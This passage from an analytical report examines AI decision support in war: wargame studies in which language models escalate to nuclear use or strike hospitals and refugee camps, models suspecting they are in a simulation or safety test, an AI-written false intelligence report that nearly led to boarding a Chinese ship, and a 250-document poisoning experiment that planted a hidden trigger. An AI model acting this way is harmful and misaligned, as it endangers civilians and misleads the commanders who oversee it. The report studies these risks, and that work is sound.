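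Explanations of the software's advice carry a similar risk. In the Israeli experiments, they made personnel as willing to approve strikes proposed by the software as strikes proposed by people. That is an improvement only if the extra approvals went mainly to valid targets. The abstract reports more thoughtful evaluation, which is a good sign, but Kahn and colleagues cite research suggesting that explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust.

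Supervisors could also slip false targets into the queue to see whether reviewers catch them, much as airport security staff are tested with images of weapons. The evidence for doing this in targeting is indirect and rests mainly on Lyell and Coiera's finding that people check an aid more carefully when its accuracy varies. False targets might also make reviewers so wary that they reject more valid ones, and someone has to ensure that a false target that passes review never reaches a weapon.

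Testing reviewers with planted faulty targets slows operations only slightly. Checking 50 of them at five minutes each takes about four hours of staff time. If reviewers caught 40, the commander could estimate that they stop about 80 per cent of such errors, with a margin of roughly ten points either way. Published accounts of Maven and Lavender contain no such estimate.

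## Crisis simulations with language models as advisers

The experiments in the previous section measured how people respond to a machine's advice. Other researchers study the advice itself by putting large language models in charge of invented countries during a simulated crisis and recording how far the models escalate. Language models already help staffs draft courses of action in Maven, so a tendency to recommend force would matter even if a person makes every decision.

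### Menus, turns and scores

The design that later studies borrowed most is from *Escalation Risks from LLMs in Military and Diplomatic Contexts* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024). Elbaum and Panter (2025) explain how it works in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*. One model plays eight countries, each with its own history and aims, for 14 simulated days. Every day, each country picks actions from a list of 27 that ranges from peace talks to nuclear attack. A language model then summarizes the consequences, and the summary is added to the next day's prompt. Each action has a score, from −2 for a step such as opening peace talks to 60 for a nuclear strike. The designers chose these scores, which let thirty peaceful steps cancel out one nuclear strike.

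All five models in the 2024 study escalated, sometimes suddenly and in a few cases to using nuclear weapons, though they chose peaceful actions more often than violent ones. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports that Xu and colleagues found much the same behavior in 12 newer models in 2025.

Also in 2024, Lamparth and colleagues gave a fictional crisis between the United States and China to teams drawn from 107 national-security experts, and had language models simulate such teams. The list of possible actions included no nuclear options. According to *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), the models' responses could be more aggressive than the experts' and changed when details of the scenario changed.

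### One turn of a nuclear crisis

Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, built a longer game around deception and reputation. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. They choose from 30 options: eight concessions, a return to pre-crisis positions, eleven kinds of non-nuclear pressure and ten nuclear steps. Each option has a number from −95 (complete surrender) to 1,000 (strategic nuclear war), but the models receive only the descriptions.

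On each turn, both sides assess the situation, predict each other's next move, announce an intention and choose an action, which may differ from what they announced. The program then reveals both actions at once.

In one game, which had a limit of 20 turns, both sides were told that defeat would destroy their political system. By turn 19, GPT-5.2 was losing territory to Gemini. On the previous turn, it had announced a nuclear threat (350) but launched only a conventional assault (80), so Gemini predicted another conventional move. GPT-5.2 instead chose an "expanded nuclear campaign" (725), a set of tactical strikes that it described in its private reasoning as "strictly limited to military targets". The program then applied a rule that simulates accidents by giving nuclear-level actions a 5 to 15 per cent chance of moving one to three steps up the ladder. This one moved up three steps, to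 an all-out attack on cities (1,000), which destroyed Gemini's side.

### Ninety-five per cent of games

Payne ran 21 games totalling 329 turns. At least one side went to 450 or higher, where tactical nuclear use begins, in 95 per cent of the games, and to 850 or higher, the level of threats against cities, in 76 per cent. Neither side ever chose any of the eight concessions.

Accounts of the study differ on what the 95 per cent means. King's College London describes it as threats of nuclear strikes, while Payne (2026), in *Shall we play a game?*, writes that battlefield nuclear weapons were deployed in almost all games. Two of the options in the band from 450 up are only threats. But Payne found only three strategic threats before anyone had crossed the nuclear threshold, so most of these games probably included nuclear use.

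The per-game figure also makes the choice look more common than it was. Payne's table on deterrence lists 28 choices of 450 or higher that had a following turn. Final turns could add at most 42, two for each game. The two sides made about 650 choices across all the games, so 4 to 11 per cent were at this level. With 31 choices in an average game, a 5 per cent chance at each gives an 80 per cent chance of at least one such choice.

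All-out nuclear war happened three times. In two of those cases, GPT-5.2 had chosen a less extreme action, and the program escalated it by adding an accident. The forum critique *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* makes this point. Jacobs's press article *Simulated war scenarios reveal AI's tendency to push toward nuclear strikes* attributes the unintended escalations in 86 per cent of games to the models, but the program inserted them at random.

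The rules also help explain why no player gave ground. The side with the higher action gains territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a lead of five points wins. Civilian deaths don't count towards the result. A player who makes a concession moves closer to defeat and gets nothing in return. The lack of concessions is roughly what one would expect from a player who understood the scoring, though Payne finds it "remarkable, puzzling, and somewhat alarming".

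### Deadlines and opponents

GPT-5.2 behaved very differently when the game had a deadline. Against the other two models, it lost all four open-ended games but won six of the eight with a deadline. It crossed the 450 threshold in about one in six open-ended games and in every game with a deadline. Payne suspects that training in restraint made it very reluctant to use violence, but that the certainty of defeat could overcome this reluctance.

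As Payne acknowledges, the games with a deadline also used different scenarios, so the deadline may not be the whole cause. One scenario's prompt included a warning of an imminent attack and the statement that "success requires decisive nuclear action". The fairest test is a contest over mining rights, in which the side holding more land after 15 turns takes everything. Its prompt doesn't mention nuclear weapons, but GPT-5.2 used one against Claude when it was behind on the last turn, and won. The evidence comes from only a few games, but if the deadline's effect is real, it is a problem for software that armed forces buy to save time, because they will rely on that software most when time is short.

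Escalation also depended on the opponent. When GPT-5.2 played itself in a scenario about keeping allies, neither side went beyond nuclear signalling (125) in 40 turns. When it played Claude in the same scenario, the peak was 575, and when Claude played Gemini, the peak was 850. A model that looks safe in tests against a restrained opponent may therefore behave differently against an aggressive one.

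### Asking for a recommendation

Real staff are more likely to ask a model for a recommendation than to have it act as president. Jensen and colleagues, from CSIS and the company Scale AI, tested models as advisers in August 2026. Their benchmark has 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. Eight models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered every version of each question five times, giving about 380,000 responses. In the escalation scenarios, the models chose among doing nothing, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening or using nuclear force.

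The models recommended nuclear use in less than 2 per cent of responses, and Claude never did. Nuclear threats were much more common, at 8 to 22 per cent depending on the model. All five answers agreed for only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts. For 24 per cent, the same model gave both nuclear and non-nuclear answers, which an officer who asked only once would not see.

The country being advised had a large effect on how often the models chose a nuclear option, which they did in 31 per cent of responses for North Korea and 10 per cent for the United States. Jensen and colleagues don't call this bias, because countries have different nuclear doctrines and the models often cited those doctrines. Three of the eight models chose a nuclear option significantly more often, by 4 to 8 percentage points, when the question also mentioned a threat to the state's survival and the option of a strategic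 nuclear strike.

Doctrine is a less convincing explanation for the results of *I gave five AIs the nuclear button* (Fitoussi, 2026), an informal test from November. In its scenario, a missile battery is about to kill 1,000 of the player's civilians, and destroying it would kill 1,000 enemy civilians. Claude Sonnet 5.5 ordered the strike in 27 of 32 runs when the enemy civilians were Iranian and in none when they were American. The larger Claude Opus 5.5 did not show this pattern, so a headquarters could change the advice it gets by switching models within one product line.

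The language used can also change what a model recommends. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, asked nine models whether a nuclear power should destroy an opponent that could not retaliate, with 30 runs for each combination of model, language and scenario. When the nuclear power was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 per cent of runs in English and in none in Japanese. Five other models, including GPT-5.2, launched in most runs whatever the language. Instructing Claude Sonnet to do all its reasoning in English raised its launch rate from 40 to 93 per cent in the same scenario.

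### Strikes on civilian targets

A model can also give unlawful advice in conflicts far below the nuclear level. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) adapted the 2024 design to an air war between six countries. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 each played 30 games of 14 turns. Fifteen of the 30 available actions were strikes, with five each on military targets, dual-use targets such as bridges and power stations, and civilian targets such as hospitals and refugee camps.

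| Model | Games with a strike on a civilian target | Such strikes per game |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | About two thirds | 3.47 |
| GPT-4o | About one third | 1.50 |
| Gemini 2.5 | About one sixth | 0.90 |

The strikes also became more harmful over time. Drinkall gave each civilian or dual-use target an expected death toll based on past attacks, from 5 for a bridge to 221 for a residential area. The average expected toll per strike rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. These estimates are rough, but the increase suggests that a short test can miss what a model does late in a long crisis.

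Each game involves 252 choices, because six countries choose three actions on each of 14 turns. Even Llama attacked a civilian target in only about 1.4 per cent of those choices, but that rate is far too high for a planning tool. At that rate, a headquarters that received 250 suggestions a day would have to catch three or four unlawful ones.

### Ways to reduce escalation

Elbaum and Panter argue that calls to restrict language models are premature because users can reduce escalation with simple changes. They reran the 2024 game with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training, and played ten games for each version.

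| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None (temperature 1) | 6.37 | |
| Short summary of research on escalation | About 5.9 | 8% |
| Instruction to weigh goals against risks | 4.61 | 28% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Instruction to think about de-escalation first | 2.76 | 57% |

The best instruction added fewer than 50 words to a prompt of about 1,800. The escalation score on the last day was 6.5 with the instruction and 11.1 without it, so the countries still escalated, but less. The instruction also eliminated nuclear strikes, although there had been only about six in the ten original games.

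Temperature is a setting that controls how random a model's output is. If a model gives an option the probability *p* at temperature 1, then at temperature *T* the probability becomes proportional to

*p*^(1/*T*).

Lowering the temperature makes a model's most likely choice even more likely. Suppose a model chooses between talks and a strike in a single step. If the strike has a 10 per cent chance at temperature 1, it has about a 1 per cent chance at 0.5. If it has a 60 per cent chance at temperature 1, that rises to 69 per cent at 0.5, and near zero the model almost always strikes. A low temperature reduced escalation in this game because extreme actions were rare to begin with. In the nuclear benchmark, Gemini gave the most consistent answers on escalation and also recommended nuclear use most often.

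The instructions show that users can steer a model away from escalation, but a prompt that demands victory can steer it toward escalation. A lower escalation score also does not necessarily mean better advice, since a country that gives in to every threat would score very low. Elbaum and Panter acknowledge that their game does not measure whether countries achieve their aims.

### What the menu does to the result

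Half the actions the models can choose in Drinkall's simulation are strikes, and Drinkall concedes that this may have encouraged aggression. Comparing the models with a player who picks actions at random is one way to check.

| Option | Share of the menu | Share of the models' choices |
|---|---|---|
| Strike on a civilian target (Drinkall) | 17% | 0.4 to 1.4% |
| Level 450 or higher (Payne) | 20% | 4 to 11% |
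| Nuclear threat (Jensen and colleagues) | 20% | 8 to 22% |
| Nuclear use (Jensen and colleagues) | 20% | Under 2% |

The models mostly avoided the worst options, so the menus alone did not produce the results. But some models chose nuclear threats about as often as a random player would. A menu can still distort the advice by omitting options. When Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" to a sample of questions, models chose it in 19 per cent of escalation responses. The alternatives the models proposed mostly combined the listed options or attached conditions, such as diplomacy backed by pressure.

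In many of these games, a language model also decides what happens after each move. Matlin (2026), in *Position*, warns that the model's wording determines both what a country attempts and what happens in the game as a result. If the model describes every naval patrol as a provocation, the players will escalate in response to that description.

### Models that know it is a game

Touchent presented the launch decision as a move in a board game because several models refused to answer a direct question about a nuclear strike. The launch rates therefore measure how the models behave in a game, and the models might refuse a real request. That possibility is only partly reassuring, because officers also test plans in wargames and could easily phrase a question as a game move.

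Models can also suspect a simulation without being told. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), a British government study of AI agents, most models considered, in a majority of runs, whether the internet services they reached were simulated. A model that thinks nobody can die may be more violent than it would be in a real crisis, and one that suspects a safety test may be more restrained, so it is unknown whether simulations overstate or understate how violent models would be. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026) offers a small comparison with reality. Models analysed the war with Iran as it unfolded and did not default to apocalyptic predictions, although predicting a war is a different task from choosing the next move in one.

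### No one to refuse, and no one to compare with

In the games, the program carries out whatever the model chooses, but when a model serves as an adviser, a person can reject its recommendation. Scale AI's *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026) states that AI should not make nuclear decisions, and seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said that humans will keep control of them. Payne agrees that nobody is handing nuclear codes to ChatGPT, but is more concerned about models that advise human strategists and support combat decisions at lower levels.

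An officer who can reject a model's advice reduces the risk of acting on dangerous recommendations but does not remove it. Suppose a model gives dangerously aggressive advice one time in ten and the officer rejects four fifths of it. The officer then accepts a dangerous recommendation in 2 per cent of decisions. Over 20 decisions in one crisis, the chance of accepting at least one is 33 per cent if the errors are independent. The officer may reject fewer dangerous recommendations late in a crisis, after several earlier recommendations have turned out well.

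The lack of a human comparison is a bigger problem for claims that models are unusually aggressive. Payne calls the rate of nuclear use remarkably high by historical standards. But leaders in real crises faced real deaths, and Payne notes that nuclear weapons have never been used in a crisis between great powers. The right comparison would be with people playing the same game under the same rules, but the study has none. The experts in the 2024 experiment provide such a comparison, but only for older models and a crisis without nuclear options. Jensen and colleagues left out human answers because experts disagree so much that the study would have needed a large group of them. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) compares eight models with the record of territorial disputes involving superpowers from 1945 to 2015. This comparison is useful, but the leaders in those disputes weren't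 choosing from a menu or trying to win a game.

### Why the models escalate

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate*, argue that games between models provide evidence about models but very little about how people behave in a nuclear crisis. They attribute the models' escalation to the training texts. The classic books on nuclear strategy are about threats and resolve, governments publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, and little has been written about how to accept defeat. This explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested it by changing the texts.

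Payne anticipated a related objection, that the Cold War setting might have led the models to act out a familiar script. He replies that three models with the same briefings behaved in three different ways, and that each kept its style whichever country it played. That is a good answer to the claim that the setting dictated the results, but the scoring could still have affected them, because all three models played under rules that reward the higher action.

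In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) ran their own game between two nuclear-armed states and concluded that the cause of escalation is still unknown and needs research. Changing the rules of Payne's game so that a concession saved lives, and those lives counted towards the result, could help identify it. The scoring was probably responsible if the models then began to concede, while their training would be a more likely explanation if they still refused.

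## The United States and China: the fear of deciding more slowly

The United States and China are both buying decision-support software, and each is hurrying partly because of the other. The Pentagon wants faster decisions partly because it fears falling behind China, according to Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*. In January 2026 Hegseth announced a strategy to give AI tools to about three million military and civilian staff. China's military leaders are also motivated by their low confidence in their own officers' decisions.

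### What the Chinese military has asked for

The most detailed public evidence on China comes from the procurement documents of its military, the People's Liberation Army (PLA). *China's Military AI Wish List*, a CSET study (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), examined more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024.

Some of the requests resemble parts of Maven. They are for programs that match intelligence from different sources to a target's location, or that recognise and track objects in satellite images. Many concern ships and submarines, which would matter in a war over Taiwan. One is for a system that can control more than 80 aircraft at once over more than 200 miles. The PLA also wants software that collects news, social media posts and business data and predicts unrest, political tension and natural disasters. At least one request is for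 help planning a military response to such events.

The requests show only what the PLA wants. Most have small budgets, and many set deadlines of three to six months, which suggests they are for prototypes. Probasco and colleagues don't know whether the requests led to working systems or how well any of them perform. The figure of 9,000 is also a poor measure of demand for decision support, because it includes requests for robots, virtual-reality equipment and factory automation. But the study covers only public documents, and the PLA may be keeping its best systems secret.

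### What it has tested

In April 2026 the press reported on a trial of a "digital chief of staff" from China's National University of Defense Technology. Digi24's *Inteligența artificială militară a Chinei i-a depășit pe comandanții umani*, a Romanian article based on the South China Morning Post, says the program combines a language model with live battlefield data. Its main job is to identify the most important information a commander lacks.

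The researchers compared it with five officers, who had an average of 12 years' service, in a simulated landing on a defended coast. At one point the program detected an enemy armoured battalion moving, checked this against military doctrine and flagged that nobody had located the enemy's reserves, which might be waiting in ambush. Digi24 says the program then recommended sending scouts. La República's *China prueba una IA militar que toma decisiones en combate* (2026) says the program assigned the scouts itself, which would leave much less to the commander.

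The program reportedly made Boyd's loop, from observation to action, 43 per cent faster. If that means 43 per cent less time, a 30-minute cycle would take about 17 minutes. The gain is much smaller than the sevenfold one in the first US Air Force trial, but the American figure covered only the decision, while the Chinese one seems to include steps that software can't shorten much. Five officers are too few to show how the program compares with Chinese commanders in general, and its developers ran the test.

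The developers admit that the program struggles when a commander is new or has no record of past decisions, even though it is meant to make up for officers' inexperience. The program also relies heavily on historical data, and China has not fought a large war since 1979.

Digi24 reports that the PLA has already built the program into battalion command. Official statements are more cautious. According to California Insider's *5 Key Findings From the Pentagon Report on China’s Military*, the Pentagon's annual report of December 2025 judged that China was still developing the concepts and capabilities for "intelligentized" warfare, the Chinese term for war with AI throughout the force. In late July 2026 President Xi Jinping told the PLA to "gradually build an intelligent military system", according to *Enhance use of AI to develop intelligent military* (Varma, 2026). China therefore probably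 has many prototypes and some units testing them. There is no good public evidence that it has an equivalent of Maven in daily use across its forces, and none of its systems has been used in a war like those in Iran or Ukraine.

The gap could close quickly. According to the same Pentagon report, as covered by DefenseScoop (2025), the PLA can draw on China's commercial and academic AI through a policy called military-civil fusion.

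### How the Chinese military press reads Maven

The PLA Daily, the Chinese military's newspaper, follows the American Maven system closely. In October 2026 its website, 中国军网, published *美军以Maven系统推动智能转型* ("US Military Uses Maven System to Drive Intelligent Transformation"), which describes Maven as permanent infrastructure of American command. The article says that in Iran the system quickly screened over 1,000 key targets and cut the kill chain to minutes.

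They take their examples from foreign media, including the figure of 1,000, whose meaning is unclear. Chinese officers who read it as proof of what software can do may overestimate how much AI contributed to the pace in Iran. Americans can make the same mistake when they read that a Chinese program "outperformed" human commanders. Each military then tries to keep up with an exaggerated idea of what the other can do.

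The article also says that Maven's recognition gets worse under jamming, in cities, and against camouflage and decoys, that storing so much secret data together is a security risk, and that the volume of output can overload commanders. These criticisms are reasonable, and each also points to a way to attack the system. The PLA has itself requested software for jamming communications.

The paper has promised for years that AI will not replace commanders on its own side. In *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, Lim (2026) doubts that it can keep this promise. Even if it does, algorithms may still filter what commanders see, as Watson (2026) points out in *Algorithmic Speed and the Future of Lethality*.

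### When striking first pays

The usual argument that speed makes crises less stable is that an attacker who can find and hit many targets within hours may destroy missiles and headquarters before the other side can move or use them, which makes striking first more attractive and waiting more dangerous. By this reasoning, each side knows that the other is making the same calculation, so both may attack out of fear even if neither wants a war.

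A simple model makes the argument more precise. Suppose a country in a crisis can strike now or wait. Peace costs it 0, striking first costs 40 and being struck costs 100. If the chance that the other side will attack is *p*, waiting costs 100*p* on average. Striking pays once 100*p* is more than 40, which means once the chance of being attacked exceeds 40 per cent. In general,

threshold = cost of striking first / cost of being struck.

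| Situation | Cost of striking first | Cost of being struck | Striking pays above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 40 | 100 | 40% |
| Speed makes a first strike more effective | 20 | 100 | 20% |
| Better warning limits the damage | 40 | 60 | 67% |
| Both | 20 | 60 | 33% |

If each country puts the chance of an attack at 30 per cent, both should wait in the first case and strike in the second. A country that knows its rival's threshold has fallen also has reason to raise its own estimate of the chance of an attack, which adds to the danger.

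The last row matters because the same software can find enemy launchers for an attack and give warning when they move. With these numbers, the combined effect is slightly destabilising. If speed has reduced the loss from striking first to 20, warning must reduce the loss from being struck to 50 to bring the threshold back to 40 per cent.

Leaders usually have more options than the model's two, attacking or doing nothing. They can also disperse their forces, put them on alert or talk. Some of these steps change *p*, because an alert may look like preparation for an attack. Peace may also involve a loss. If a government expects to lose 20 by backing down, its expected loss from waiting is 20 + 80*p*, and the threshold falls from 40 to 25 per cent without any new technology. Between nuclear powers, a first strike that leaves the enemy able to retaliate may lead to almost as great a loss as being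 struck. If the attacker would lose 90 by striking first and 100 by being struck, the threshold is 90 per cent. The model therefore fits a conventional missile attack on air bases better than an all-out war.

### The case that speed can calm a crisis

Most importantly, the original model leaves out a leader's option to wait and decide later. Suppose the chance of an attack is 50 per cent. In the original model, striking brings a loss of 40 and waiting an average loss of 50, so the leader should strike. Now suppose that software will always detect an attack early enough for the leader to strike first. Half the time no attack comes and the loss is 0, and half the time the leader strikes and the loss is 40. The average loss from waiting is then 20, half the loss from striking at once. Waiting would still be the better choice if the software gave timely warning of just over a third of attacks.

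A faster force can wait longer before acting, because it needs less time to respond. This assumes that its warnings are accurate, and a false alarm could start a war that nobody planned.

The Atlantic Council's *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare* gives some support to both camps. It finds that escalation depends on what an attack hits and how many people it kills, not on whether AI was involved, but also that the speed and opacity of AI increase the risk of misperception. These findings come from interviews, a workshop and hypothetical scenarios, so they show what experts expect rather than how governments behave.

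In 2022 the economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay argued instead that AI makes people more important in war. They reason that a decision requires good data and a judgement about what matters as well as a prediction, so data and judgement become more valuable as AI makes prediction easier. They expect wars with AI to involve a lot of confusion and organisational friction rather than to be quick contests between machines. In terms of the model, software might estimate *p*, but somebody still has to decide whether being struck counts as a loss of 100 or 60, and how large a loss backing down would be.

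This is a good argument that human judgement will be needed, but weaker evidence that leaders will make time for it. Whether speed calms a crisis depends largely on how a headquarters uses the hours it saves. Before the strike in Minab, Central Command had saved hours on its target lists but still had not checked old records.

### The Chinese ship

On 18 September 2026, CNN first reported the best-documented example of AI nearly causing a clash between the United States and China. The article, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), relies on four anonymous sources.

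In the spring, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the American military saying that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* gives the fullest account. Special Operations Command Pacific, in Hawaii, had supplied information about the ship's cargo list, and an analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about it. The chatbot combined open sources with secret intercepted signals and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report and sent it out.

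The military treated it like any other report and prepared to intercept the ship. Two of the sources said armed personnel were getting ready to board, and aircraft were already in the air. Shortly before the operation, officials looked at the report more closely, found that AI had helped produce it and discovered the mistake. One source called the report "entirely false".

CNN could not establish what the ship was really carrying, and neither the command in Hawaii nor the Pentagon responded to its questions. According to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), CNN did not say where the ship was bound. A later article, Homeland Security News Wire's *The Data Is the Target*, claims the cargo was meant for Iran. Iran would be the obvious suspicion during that war, but the earlier report doesn't confirm it.

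It is also unclear whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one. In most retellings, the chatbot itself drew on the government's secret holdings, which would suggest a government system. The Indian Express's *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* says the analyst fed it the secret material. If the chatbot was commercial, doing so would have been a serious security breach as well as an analytical error.

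A source told CNN that the report "almost started a war", which may be too strong. Intelligence agencies made a similar mistake without a chatbot in 1993, when the United States wrongly accused another Chinese ship, the *Yinhe*, of carrying chemical-weapons ingredients to Iran. China eventually allowed an inspection, which found none. The accusation caused a lasting grievance but no fighting. An armed boarding without consent, in the middle of a war, would have been considerably more dangerous.

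Officers learn to trust the standard report format because it normally means that an analyst has weighed the sources. Here software supplied both the format and the conclusion, so a guess looked like a checked finding. The Indian Express also reports that similar errors have turned up elsewhere in American intelligence, and that some officials feel AI has increased the pressure on analysts to produce reports quickly.

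Chinese commentators drew a similar lesson. Shen Yi of Fudan University in Shanghai warned of the risks when speed takes precedence over verification, according to *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (Feng, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times. The warning was about American software, but it applies equally to the PLA's programs, which are also meant to save time.

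### Bad data as a route to escalation

In the first-strike model, bad data changes a leader's estimate of *p*. Suppose the real chance of an attack is 10 per cent, but faulty analysis makes it look like 45. The leader then strikes, accepting a loss of 40 to avoid an expected loss of 10, although neither side's weapons or intentions have changed. The ship incident was a milder example, in which a false belief about China's actions nearly led the United States to use force.

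Nobody has reported that an enemy planted the false information about the ship, but governments have reasons to try this kind of deception. The Lieber Institute's *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025) argues that the United States should secretly corrupt the data used to train its adversaries' military AI.

An attacker may need little material to corrupt a model. ExecutiveGov's *Securing Defense AI Against Data Manipulation* describes an experiment by Anthropic and two British institutes in which 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a hidden flaw in language models of every size tested. The flaw made a model produce gibberish when it met a trigger word. A headquarters would notice gibberish at once, so the experiment doesn't show that an attacker could make a model quietly misidentify a ship's cargo. It would be simpler to forge something the model will read, such as a shipping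 record. The PLA has requested software that searches the open web, which would be especially exposed to such forgeries.

An attacker may intend only to hide a few launchers, but the victim could draw a much more alarming conclusion. RAND's *Adversarial artificial intelligence* (2026), a study for the British government, lists attribution among the problems such attacks raise. A commander whose warning system fails during a crisis can't easily tell a fault from sabotage, and one would expect such sabotage just before an attack.

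Honest signals can also be misread. If Washington pulls back an aircraft carrier to show restraint, it relies on someone in Beijing understanding the gesture. Software that sorts thousands of ship movements and news reports might classify the move as routine, or as preparation for an attack from farther away. Probasco and colleagues therefore think the United States may need new ways of signalling to China.

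### Hotlines, pauses and checks at home

A hotline to Beijing would probably have been more useful after a boarding, to stop the two navies from shooting at each other, than beforehand, to check what the ship was carrying. An American officer who called to ask about the cargo would have revealed what the Americans suspected, and they would hardly have believed a denial from the government they suspected of smuggling. China also doesn't always answer such calls. In February 2023, it declined one from the American defence secretary after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

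An agreed pause would give officials time to check. The two countries could promise, for example, to wait 24 hours before boarding each other's merchant ships. At 15 knots, a cargo ship covers 360 nautical miles in that time, so the pause would make little difference in mid-ocean but might let a ship already close to port reach it. Pauses are much harder to arrange for missile strikes, because a country that keeps the promise gets struck if its rival breaks it, and neither can see whether the other's software is waiting.

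The United States can introduce checks on its own use of AI without an agreement with any other country. CNN's sources said that the American government has no single standard for verifying what its AI tools produce. It could require every intelligence report to state where AI was used, and require a person to read the original intelligence before any armed action against another major power. In the case of the ship, the discovery would then have come on the day the report arrived instead of in the last moments before the operation. IAPS's *AI Decision Support Systems* proposes broader measures, namely clear human accountability, research on reliability, purchasing standards and training. These would take years, whereas a labelling rule could take effect within weeks.

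China would need similar rules for its own systems, and Washington can't impose them. Probasco and colleagues consider a binding agreement unlikely but think talks could produce minimum technical standards. The 2024 statement by the two countries' leaders on human control of nuclear weapons would not have covered the boarding of a ship. Chinese analysts quoted by Feng want joint crisis mechanisms that don't require either side to share its models or data. That condition makes talks easier, but each side would then have to take the other's word about how it checks its software.

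## Nuclear forces: warning time and human control

Commanders in a conventional campaign can choose to take longer over a target, but in a nuclear attack the flight time of the incoming missiles limits how long leaders have to decide, and they cannot undo their decision. Armed forces want to use AI to save some of that time. Several nuclear-armed states have promised to keep people in control, but most of their promises cover less than they seem to.

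### From launch to order

A missile fired from a Russian silo takes about 30 minutes to reach the United States. Warning comes either from satellites that detect the heat of the engines or from coastal radars that pick up missiles launched from submarines, according to the National Park Service's *Countdown to Doomsday*. In a timeline by Global Zero (2020), a group that campaigns against nuclear weapons, a satellite detects the hot plume about one minute after launch and alerts several command centres at once.

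Crews at NORAD, the US-Canadian command that watches for attacks on North America, then assess whether the attack is real. If it seems real, senior officers confer with the president, and commanders explain the options for striking back and the consequences of each. The president chooses, and the military sends a coded order to the launch crews. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a Washington group that works on nuclear risks, says the launch process takes two minutes for land-based missiles and twelve for those on submarines.

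Estimates of the president's share of this time differ. Bruce Blair, a former launch control officer, put it at no more than 10 minutes, according to The Japan Times (2017). A Nuclear Threat Initiative timeline leaves two to three minutes at best, because confirming that the attack is real takes up so much of the half hour.

The deadline exists because the United States wants to be able to fire its land-based missiles before incoming warheads destroy them, a practice called launch on warning. According to a 1975 RAND report published by the National Security Archive (2019), Minuteman missiles would reach high altitude about seven minutes after the president's decision. That figure allows a rough time budget. Analysts usually estimate that a missile from a submarine near the coast arrives in 10 to 15 minutes, so the second column assumes 12.

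| | Land-based missile | Submarine missile |
|---|---|---|
| Flight time | 30 min | 12 min |
| Detection | 1 min | 1 min |
| Escape of American missiles | 7 min | 7 min |
| Left for assessment, conference, options and decision | 22 min | 4 min |

A president could let the deadline pass, since American submarines at sea would survive and could fire later. Critics of launch on warning have therefore long proposed taking land-based missiles off high alert. Ford (2010), in *Playing for Time on the Edge of the Apocalypse*, presents both their proposals and the counterargument that the ability to launch quickly strengthens deterrence. Changing the policy would give a president far more time than any software could, but the United States has kept the option to launch on warning since the Cold War.

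### Where AI could enter

Nuclear early-warning systems are already partly automatic. Agahi (2026) writes in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* that AI could change how they process, verify and present information.

| Step | What people and machines do now | What AI could add |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Satellites spot a hot plume | Tell missiles from other sources of heat and light |
| Assessment | Crews compare satellite and radar data | Merge the data and estimate how certain the warning is |
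| Conference | Officers connect and brief the president | Summarise the situation |
| Options | Commanders present strike plans | Adapt the plans and predict their effects |
| Order | The military transmits a coded message | Route the message around damaged links |
| Protecting forces | Commanders move bombers, submarines and launchers | Choose routes and schedule the moves |

Software that disperses bombers sooner may also alarm the other side sooner, because bombers taking off to survive an attack look much like bombers taking off to carry one out.

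It is uncertain how far the United States has integrated AI into its nuclear forces. In War on the Rocks' *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, Paul Scharre and Michael Depp say that nuclear uses of AI are "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, although work continues on AI to protect nuclear command networks from hackers. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* warns that integration is under way without adequate safeguards. Both can be right, since even low-priority work may be moving faster than the safety reviews.

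### Three false alarms, and the moon

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD showed a large Soviet missile attack because data from a training tape had got into the live warning system. Fighters took off, as did the president's airborne command post, without the president aboard. Staff checked the satellites and radars directly, found no missiles and ended the alert within minutes. Faster software reading the same data would only have reported the false attack sooner. A program that compared the screens with the raw sensor data would have helped, but it wouldn't have needed AI.

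On 3 June 1980, displays at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles, showed changing numbers of incoming missiles. The warning network constantly sent test messages reporting zero missiles, and a failing 46-cent chip had begun to replace some of the zeros with twos. Bomber crews started their engines. Officers doubted the warning because the numbers made no sense and the sensors had detected nothing. The fault came back three days later. More speed would not have helped here either, but an ordinary check for garbled messages would have caught the error.

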